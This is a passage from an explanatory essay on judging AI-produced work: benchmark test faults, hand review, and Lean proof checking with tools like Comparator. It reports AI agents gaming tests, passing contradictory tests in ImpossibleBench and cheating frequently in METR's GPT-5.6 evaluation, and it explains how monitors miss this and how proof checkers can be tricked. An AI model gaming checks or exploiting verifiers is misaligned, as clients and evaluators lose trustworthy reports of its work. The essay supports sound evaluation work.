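Many faults got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown corresponds to the following numbers of tasks:

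| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One task, from the Python code checker pylint, was to produce diagrams that show the types declared in the code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer had added but the task description doesn't mention. A solution that draws correct diagrams but gives the function a different name therefore fails before any diagram is checked. Another task's description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others that the same developer had fixed at the same time.

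OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 59.4% of the 138 it audited and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share of faulty tasks in the benchmark could be higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, although The Decoder reported that it did.

A faulty test can also favour models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which rivals do well, but OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, such as the pylint task.

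OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

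Some of these tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Models can pass some "broken" tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, or about 587. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, reproduced the original fix from its training data, or passed because a test was weak.

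METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found far fewer false rejections in SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI did. It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 AI-written changes from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected valid work on only one task, though with so few tasks the true share could be as high as 19%. METR also used whatever failures its models produced, including some from models much weaker than o3, while OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing.

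### Tests that accept wrong work

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. They had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task, then ran these on the developers' original fix and on AI-written fixes that had passed the old tests. If an AI-written fix behaved differently from the original, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the old tests were too weak.

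They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 13 of which were in both selections. The new tests exposed the following wrong fixes for those tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks with weak tests | AI fixes that had passed | Wrong fixes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 23 of 300 | 599 | 170 (28.4%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26 of 500 | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |

These percentages apply only to the tasks with weak tests, so the error rate across the benchmark is much lower. But GPT-4o's tests also have gaps and may have missed other wrong fixes.

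One task was to make a charting library handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test removed values from both the x and the y data, but didn't cover values missing only from x. One AI-written fix passed the test but stopped with an error in that case.

Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results. When a result ran over two lines, for example, the program could mistake a comment for a test name. Correcting the program alone exposed 64 wrong fixes in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Together, the new tests and the corrected program exposed 345 wrong fixes. A client's verdict can therefore be wrong even when the tests are good, if the software that runs them or reports the results fails.

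A program can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but the 31 mentioned above had passed the tests.

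The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

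Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests were wrong to accept them regardless of the specification. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Accepting those was an error only if the client's specification included the conventions. METR warns that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

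METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none that a project could accept as it was. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four. Maintainers had taken about 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks themselves, so a passing change could still save time.

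The gap persists with newer models. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), Cognition published a benchmark in June 2026 that tests whether maintainers would accept a change, using criteria from more than 20 maintainers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met those criteria in 13.4% of cases on the benchmark's hardest tasks. Hyrax, a vendor, generalizes this result to all AI-written changes in its headline, which says 86.6% of them fail.

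### What a pass is worth

As the earlier example with 1,000 deliverables showed, the value of a pass depends on how much of the work is right. In general, let p be the share of submissions that are right, a the share of right work that the suite fails, and b the share of wrong work that it passes. The share of passes that are right is then:

```
        p(1 − a)
-------------------------
 p(1 − a)  +  (1 − p)b
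```

If 60% of submissions are right and the suite fails 10% of right work and passes 20% of wrong work, this gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or about 87%. The same suite gives very different results for better and worse providers:

| Right submissions | Share of passes that are right | Share of failures that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 5% |
| 60% | 87% | 16% |
| 95% | 99% | 70% |

The last column helps explain why OpenAI and METR reached such different figures for the same benchmark. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures. A client of a very good provider should therefore check the tests before blaming it for a failure.

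The study by Yu and colleagues doesn't give a value for b, the share of wrong fixes that pass the tests. Yu and colleagues report how many passing fixes were wrong. To calculate b, a client also needs to know how many wrong fixes the tests rejected.

Repeated attempts make false acceptance much more likely. If a suite passes 20% of wrong work, the probability that at least one of eight independent wrong attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Suppose an agent solves 600 of 1,000 tasks correctly and makes up to eight wrong attempts on each of the other 400. The suite still passes 540 right solutions, but the number of wrong ones it passes rises from 80 with one attempt per task to about 333, so only 62% of the solutions that pass are right.

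Real attempts are not independent. An agent that keeps making the same mistake will keep failing, while one that learns from each failure what the test expects may need fewer than eight attempts. Either way, a client should know how many attempts the agent made before it passed. Giving the agent only one attempt at a final check on new cases avoids most of the problem with repeated attempts.

### Agents that satisfy the test and not the task

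The wrong work described so far passed by accident, but an agent may also try to pass the tests at the expense of the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by making the tests contradict the written task. It used two versions each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of shorter programming problems. In the "one-off" version, one test expected a wrong result, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, one test expected 2 and another expected 3 for the same input.

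Agents were told to follow the description and to stop if a test contradicted it, so an honest agent should score 0% and any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The rates were higher on tasks whose original versions were easier, which suggests that the models did not cheat only when the work was too hard for them.

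These rates depended strongly on the conditions, as results for the conflicting tasks show:

| Change in conditions | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% |
| Option to report a faulty task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% → 12% |
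| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% → 38% |

The option to report a faulty task made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. It is still an easy precaution, and it could also help with false rejections, because a provider who noticed that a test contradicted the description could report the contradiction instead of choosing which one to follow.

Clients also have to decide how to score such behaviour when they find it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with detected cheating:

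| Treatment of these runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removed the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that the 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and had to approve METR's post.

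Counting a run as a failure if the agent cheated to pass the tests seems right if the client is paying for the task and not for the test result. Agreeing on this rule before the work starts avoids a dispute later. But the rule only works if the client can detect the cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which are more like paid work.

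### Hiding tests and having someone else write them

A client can hide the tests until the work is finished. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer learn from the tests. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored much of their performance on the original tasks and still prevented some cheating.

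Hiding tests doesn't make them more accurate. SWE-bench's tests are hidden, yet they rejected correct solutions to the pylint task and accepted the wrong fixes that Yu and colleagues found. Hiding tests also doesn't help much if the answers are already public.

The client can avoid the pylint problem by publishing every requirement and hiding only the test cases. The ticket client would tell the provider the full rule, including the order of the list and the name of the function, but would keep the test lists secret. The client could also commit to those lists by publishing a digest of them before the work starts.

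As with acceptance criteria, someone other than the provider can write the tests. Carlini and Sumner both benefited from test suites that existed before their agents started. But outsiders also wrote SWE-bench's tests, and the audits still found many faults because the test writers had one particular solution in mind. A test writer should therefore work from the specification, and a second person should try to solve the task from the description alone. If a reasonable solution fails, the client can correct the description or the test before any payment depends on it.

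AI models can do some of this work. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task generating extra tests, but running them all took 300 hours of computing time, and people still had to review the differences. In OpenAI's second audit, the agents were somewhat more lenient than the engineers, finding 200 broken tasks to the engineers' 249.

### Looking for gaps in the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects mistakes. Software makes many small changes to a working program, each producing a "mutant", and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite's score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. It works like Lahiri's altered outputs, except that the changes are made to the program. For the ticket program, three mutants might look like this:

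```
Original:  [t for t in tickets if tickets.count(t) == 1]
Mutant 1:  [t for t in tickets if tickets.count(t) >= 1]
Mutant 2:  [t for t in tickets if tickets.count(t) != 2]
Mutant 3:  [t for t in tickets if tickets.count(t) < 2]
```

Mutant 1 keeps every ticket, so it fails the test on [1,2,3,2,4]. Mutant 2 passes all three tests in the client's suite even though it keeps tickets scanned three times. The client can catch it by adding a fourth test that expects [6] from [5,5,5,6]. Mutant 3 always gives the same result as the original, because every ticket on the list occurs at least once. No test can catch it, so someone has to recognize this and leave it out of the score.

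A high mutation score shows that the suite detects small changes to this program. If the program is based on a misreading of the request, its mutants are too, and the suite may be as well. Mutation testing also doesn't measure false rejections. Yu and colleagues compared the original fix with agents' actual mistakes. This gives more direct evidence about agents' work, but it requires a trusted solution and a supply of wrong ones.

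Property-based testing finds cases that nobody thought of. The client states a rule, such as "the list contains every ticket scanned exactly once and no other tickets", and software checks it on thousands of randomly generated inputs. Nobody has to work out the expected output for each input. For the charting library, testing a rule about missing data on inputs with random gaps in x and y would soon have produced a case with gaps only in x.

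Random inputs need to include the relevant cases often enough to test them. If the software makes lists of five ticket numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeated number, so even thousands of lists would probably not test the rule about repeats. With numbers between 1 and 5, about 96% of the lists contain a repeat.

Bun provides some evidence for a related method called fuzzing, which runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and usually looks for crashes. After the new version passed the whole suite, Sumner's team fuzzed all the parts of Bun that read code and data files. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes for faults that about 1.39 million checks had missed. However, fuzzing that looks only for crashes would not detect a program that returns the wrong list of tickets without crashing.

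### Reviewing a sample by hand

People can notice faults that no test covers, as METR's maintainers did. A client who can't have everything reviewed can estimate how much of the passing work is wrong by having a random sample of it checked. If reviewers find 30 wrong deliverables among 200, probably between 10% and 20% of all the passing work is wrong. To find correct work that the tests rejected, reviewers also need to check some of the work that failed.

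Reviewers make mistakes too. METR's maintainers would have turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. The client can measure how often reviewers reject good work as METR did, by mixing known good work into the sample without telling them. Adding known bad work would also show how much bad work they accept. If reviewers disagree about a deliverable, the client should find out whether one of them overlooked a fault or they applied different standards. If their standards differed, the specification probably leaves out something that matters to at least one of them, and the client can add it before the next order.

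## Can a machine-checked proof show that the question asked was answered?

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof can cover every possible case. Software can also check the proof, so the client doesn't have to trust the provider or even follow the argument. But the client still has to make sure the provider proved the right statement.

### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking that each proof establishes its statement. Much recent AI work in mathematics uses Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, is the largest collection of formal mathematics. A Lean file for the ticket client might look like this:

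```
def clean (tickets : List Nat) : List Nat :=
  tickets.filter (fun t => tickets.count t == 1)

theorem clean_spec (tickets : List Nat) (t : Nat) :
    t ∈ clean tickets ↔ tickets.count t = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The definition is the program, which keeps the tickets that occur exactly once. The theorem states that, for every list and every number t, t is on the cleaned list if and only if it occurs exactly once on the original list. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. To finish the file, a person or an agent replaces `sorry` with a proof, usually a series of commands called tactics, such as "simplify" or "treat the two directions separately".

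Tactics are programs, and some are long and contain bugs. Lean therefore turns the finished proof into a record of every logical step and passes it to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks the record against the rules of Lean's logic. If a buggy tactic produces a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to review closely, and other people can write a second one independently.

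This check does not depend on who wrote the proof. An agent may have produced thousands of wrong arguments before the right one, but a client who has the proof can ignore them. The client only needs to know that the kernel is correct and that it checked this proof of this statement.

### Lean's levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. How many a client needs depends on whether the proof comes from an honest author, who may make mistakes, or a malicious one, who may try to trick the system. The reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An agent that makes many attempts may happen on a bug that lets a false proof through, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

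| Check | What it catches | What the client still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem, and mistakes made by tactics | Authors of imported files who are honest, finished their own proofs and assumed nothing false |
| Printed axioms | Unfinished proofs in anything the theorem depends on, and extra assumptions | Honest authors of imported files |
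| lean4checker | Theorems that entered the compiled files without a proper kernel check | Imported code that doesn't attack the computer or change what the statement means |
| Comparator | Code that does either of those things | A correct statement, a safe sandbox and a correct kernel |

Suppose the proof of `clean_spec` uses a smaller theorem about counting, and that theorem's proof is still `sorry`. The blue marks still appear next to `clean_spec`, because its own proof is complete. The command `#print axioms clean_spec` reveals the gap by listing every axiom, or unproved assumption, the theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but `sorryAx` means that a proof is unfinished. Any other name means that someone added an assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

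The list may also include `Lean.trustCompiler`, which means part of the proof came from running compiled code. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it relies on Lean's whole compiler. Neither lean4checker nor Comparator can check such proofs.

Lean stores its results in compiled files. The tool lean4checker reads these files and runs the proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that code added without a kernel check. However, building the project has already run the provider's tactics on the client's computer, where they can do anything the client can. A determined attacker could use them to take over the computer, and then no later check on it could be trusted.

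### How Comparator works

*Comparator* is a tool from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, which built it to support a series of AI mathematics competitions. The client writes a challenge file with the statement and `sorry` in place of the proof, like the ticket file above. The provider submits a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. The client also lists the theorems to check and the axioms the provider may use. Comparator then takes these steps:

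1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox, which restricts the files that the code can change, and exports the result in a simple format.
2. It builds and exports the solution file in the same way.
3. It compares the statements, including every definition they depend on. If the provider has changed `clean` or given `count` a new meaning, the comparison fails, even if the theorem looks the same on the screen.
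4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel. The client can also turn on a second kernel, nanoda, so that a false proof would have to get past both.

If every step succeeds, the provider has proved the client's own statement. The client must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file.

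*SafeVerify* is a similar tool that compares a compiled target file with a compiled submission. It doesn't build the files in a sandbox, so the client has to arrange that separately. By default, it rechecks only those two files, not the ones they import.

A client who wants an agent to write the program as well can leave the definition of `clean` as `sorry`. Comparator accepts any program of the right type to fill this "definition hole", as long as the provider proves the theorem for it. But `clean_spec`, like Lahiri's postcondition for the same task, doesn't limit how often a ticket appears, so a program that returned [1,1,3,4] would pass.

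In an example from the tool's documentation, a challenge asks for an answer, true or false, that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The provider gives "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer. Since every statement is equivalent to itself, the proof takes one line, and it passes every check without settling whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge has definition holes.

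### Why ordinary checks haven't been enough

Invalid proofs have got past Lean's ordinary checks several times. Niels Voss lists some of these cases in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025). Some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system, were invalid, but a bug in an old version of Lean hid their unfinished steps. Printing the axioms would have exposed them. Users also found ways to cheat a website that checked proofs automatically. In May 2025, a researcher found a bug in the kernel itself, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

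Rute thought in December 2025 that deliberate deception was still rare, and that most dubious proofs from outsiders didn't compile. The Lean Language Reference likewise describes Comparator as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. Paid agent work can be such a case, because a provider paid for each accepted proof has a reason to look for bugs to exploit.

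### When the formal statement is wrong

A formal statement that doesn't express what its author meant is a misformalization. None of the four checks can detect one, because they all take the client's statement as given. The best data on misformalizations come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities wrote the paper, and many volunteers contribute to the collection. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts by where the mistake came from:

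| Origin of the mistake | Example | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the source was clear, but the Lean statement didn't match it | The Lean version left out a condition that the source contained | 252 |
| Underspecified source: the text was right but left something unsaid | A question was meant only for sufficiently large numbers | 23 |
| Wrong source: the text wasn't what its author meant | A later account had "equal to" where the original had "at most" | 16 |

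Translation errors make up about 87% of the fixed cases. They may also be the easiest to find, because a Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the mathematics, while only a specialist can see that the source itself is wrong.

Many translation errors come from details of how Lean represents things. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 gives 0. Another misformalization concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1. The definition changed as follows:

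```
-- Before
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)

-- After
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Here `f.coeff i` is the coefficient of xⁱ. For 3x² + 5x + 1, the coefficients for i = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 5 and 3. The old definition also required the coefficients for i = 3, 4 and so on to be odd, but Lean sets these to 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any statement about all polynomials with only odd coefficients, such as "every one has exactly 17 roots", would therefore have been true, and the kernel would have correctly accepted a short proof of it. The new definition checks coefficients only up to the highest power of x that the polynomial contains.

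Contributors look for such mistakes by proving simple facts about each new definition. A proof that 3x² + 5x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have failed under the old version. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection. People who inspect its results mostly find misformalizations, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system, has solved several of the open problems.

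Errors remain even after careful review. Every contribution to the collection needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, but an audit of 100 statements found 14 that didn't match their sources, and there may be more. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove as written, so an agent with a correct proof of the intended result would have failed. Three were weaker than intended and could have let an inadequate proof pass. Half of the 100 statements were tests, library facts or textbook problems, so the error rate for research problems alone may be different.

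It helps to have a statement that other people wrote and examined before anyone claimed a proof. In 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, both long-standing questions. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection then confirmed both results.

A client who orders a new program or an obscure theorem usually has no such statement to use. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow argues that the formal version of an arbitrary result in a paper is much harder to check than that of a famous conjecture. An average referee would struggle to confirm that the formal version matches the result, even with the author's help.

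### How a community settled the meaning of Erdős Problem 728

A public website collects hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be.

Read literally, the published wording had an easy answer. If b equals n, the gap is a, and both products are a! × n!. Every number divides itself, so a can be as large as anyone likes. For instance, n = 10, b = 10 and a = 1,000 give a gap of 1,000. Formal Conjectures counts this as the only mathematical error in a source among its 291 fixed cases. The main correction was to add an upper limit on the gap:

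```
-- Before
a + b > n + C * log n

-- After
a + b > n + C * log n ∧ a + b < n + C' * log n
```

According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of the vaguely worded problem on 4 January 2026. Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, had produced the proof from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Nobody was sure that Erdős had meant this version, so participants in the website's forum discussed the wording, agreed on the intended problem and concluded that the proof was only a partial result.

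The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on 6 January. The proof shows that there are infinitely many solutions in which the gap is between two chosen multiples of log n and both a and b are between εn and (1 − ε)n, for a chosen ε below 1/2. The upper limit on b excludes the easy answer with b = n. The forum accepted this proof as a full solution. A participant then searched the literature for an earlier solution and found none.

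Both proofs were formal Lean proofs, so only the readers' judgment made one "partial" and the other "full". Erdős died in 1996, so they couldn't ask him what he had meant, but they knew the field well enough to recognize which version of his question was worth asking. They had also settled on that version before the second proof existed, so they couldn't have adjusted the question to fit it. A client with an unusual request can't expect a group of experts to do this for free.

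### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether some part of the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official statement, which accepts a proof of any of four alternatives:

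| Alternative | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | Every suitable smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Every suitable smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Unlimited | Any suitable smooth force | For some starting flow and force, the flow can't stay smooth |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Any suitable smooth force | For some starting flow and force, the flow can't stay smooth |

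A and C could both be true, because fluids might always stay smooth on their own but break down under a suitable force. So a proof of C may not settle whether fluids can break down on their own. A proof that they can would be stronger, since it would refute A and also prove C, which allows a force of zero.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof by an internal AI system. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by Willison, about 10,000 agents found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, describes the result as a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed under a smooth force, while its total kinetic energy stays limited. The force acts only in a limited region for a limited time. In The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes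 proof*, OpenAI says that it has established both C and D and doesn't intend to claim the prize.

According to Formal Conjectures, OpenAI used the formal statement from that collection and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. Because OpenAI didn't write the statement itself, it is much less likely to have chosen, knowingly or not, one that was easier to prove. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the official text.

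Mathematicians disagree about how much of the real question OpenAI answered. The Hebrew article *אחרי סערת OpenAI* in Globes reports that the proof was controversial because it relies on a force designed to make the flow break down. On this view, the central question is whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Fefferman took a different view: "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." He gave most of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the underlying method. They had already produced breakdowns in related equations, but with forces that weren't smooth, so their results didn't meet the prize conditions. Making the force smooth was the hard remaining step.

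If the proof is correct, OpenAI has answered a question that the institute agreed in advance to accept. The critics are therefore objecting more to the official statement than to the proof. Fefferman's reaction matters because he wrote that statement, but he can't speak for everyone who wanted to know about undisturbed fluids.

A newer claim addresses their question directly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down without any outside force. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. No one outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement expressed the real problem.

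Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day, written with Anthropic's model Claude, and outsiders have checked this one more thoroughly. Globes reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT and at least three other mathematicians soon ran the computer check successfully. Somebody still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it is right, because rerunning the check doesn't show that. *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, an Estonian commentary from ERR Novaator, says that several independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative had jointly confirmed the proof by early December.

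The Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided on the Riemann prize as of 2 December, according to a BBC report summarized in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. The same report says that people had not yet verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as the Riemann proof. ERR Novaator explains that the institute's rules require publication in a refereed journal, followed by two years for mathematicians to examine and accept the result. A successful Lean check doesn't replace either requirement.

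The Clay Mathematics Institute also wants a proof to give "not only certitude, but also understanding", in the words of its page on the problem, *Navier-Stokes Equation*. Lean can provide certainty about a formal statement, but people may not understand the proof. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. Buckmaster called an early AI-written proof about a related equation "the most horrendous I have ever read".

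The Lean check can't show where the ideas came from. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on drafts that he and Alpöge had worked on using OpenAI's tools. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

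### What a proof about software leaves out

A proof about a program covers only the properties in its theorem. The ticket program goes through the whole list to count each number, so a list of 100,000 scans takes about 10 billion comparisons. That may be too slow at the door, but `clean_spec` is still true because it sets no limit on running time.

A proof also covers only the parts of the system that its author modelled. `clean_spec` applies to lists of numbers, so another program has to turn the scan log into one. If the tickets "0042" and "42" belong to different guests but that program converts both to 42, the verified program will treat them as a repeated ticket and remove both guests from the list.

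Even the program that runs may differ from the one in the proof. Lean lets an author attach a faster replacement to a function. The theorem is about the original function, but the compiled program runs the replacement, and the kernel doesn't check that the two functions behave the same. SafeVerify doesn't look for such replacements, so its documentation suggests searching the source code for them.

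A well-known example of a bug in verified software comes from CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers proved that the compiled program behaves like the source program. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and described the results in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). For PowerPC processors, CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the instruction's 16-bit field, where the minimum is −32,768. The proof's model of the processor left out this limit because the developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that turns CompCert's output into machine code, would catch numbers that didn't fit. The assembler did catch this one, so the bug caused an error message rather than a faulty program.

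CompCert still did much better than the other compilers Yang and colleagues tested, all of which sometimes produced wrong code without warning. Their tests found none of the errors common in those compilers in CompCert's verified optimization stages. The proof seems to have prevented the mistakes it covered.

Other verified systems have failed in similar places. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems that each run across several computers. Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the unverified code around the verified parts. A client given a verified program should still test it, especially where it reads files, uses the network or exchanges data with other programs.

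## How is work judged when no program can check it?

Proofs and test suites work only for requirements that someone can state exactly. The specification for a report, design, legal draft or piece of research is usually a brief that describes in ordinary language what the client wants, so a person or a model has to judge whether the work fulfils it.

Suppose the ticket client asks an agent to write a report that explains why the queue at the door was so long and recommends what to change. A program can count the pages and compare the report's figures with the scan log, but it can't check whether the explanation is convincing or the recommendation sensible.

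Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that AI models have confirmed, such as factual accuracy and a new central idea. This seems most promising for narrow questions, such as whether the citations in a legal memo are accurate. He considers the overall quality of an academic paper hard to verify. He also gives a reason not to judge work by its polish, which used to be a sign of quality because better work was usually more polished, but AI models now make it easy for anyone to polish their work.

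Judges mostly mark the work against a rubric, compare it blindly with a professional's work, or ask whether a reasonable client would accept it.

### Marking the work against a rubric

A rubric breaks the brief into a list of criteria. The procedure has four steps:

1. The client, or an expert, writes the acceptance criteria.
2. The same person gives each criterion a weight and decides which ones are mandatory.
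3. The judge marks each criterion and notes the evidence.
4. A scoring rule combines the marks into a score and a verdict.

The scoring rule can change the verdict even when everyone agrees on which criteria the work meets. Suppose the ticket client's rubric has ten criteria. Eight concern presentation, such as the length, the summary and a chart of arrivals. The other two concern the analysis: the figures must match the scan log, and the recommendation must follow from the figures. The agent's report meets nine of the ten. It fails the last because it recommends a faster scanner, although its figures show that most of the delay came from arguments over duplicate tickets.

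| Scoring rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
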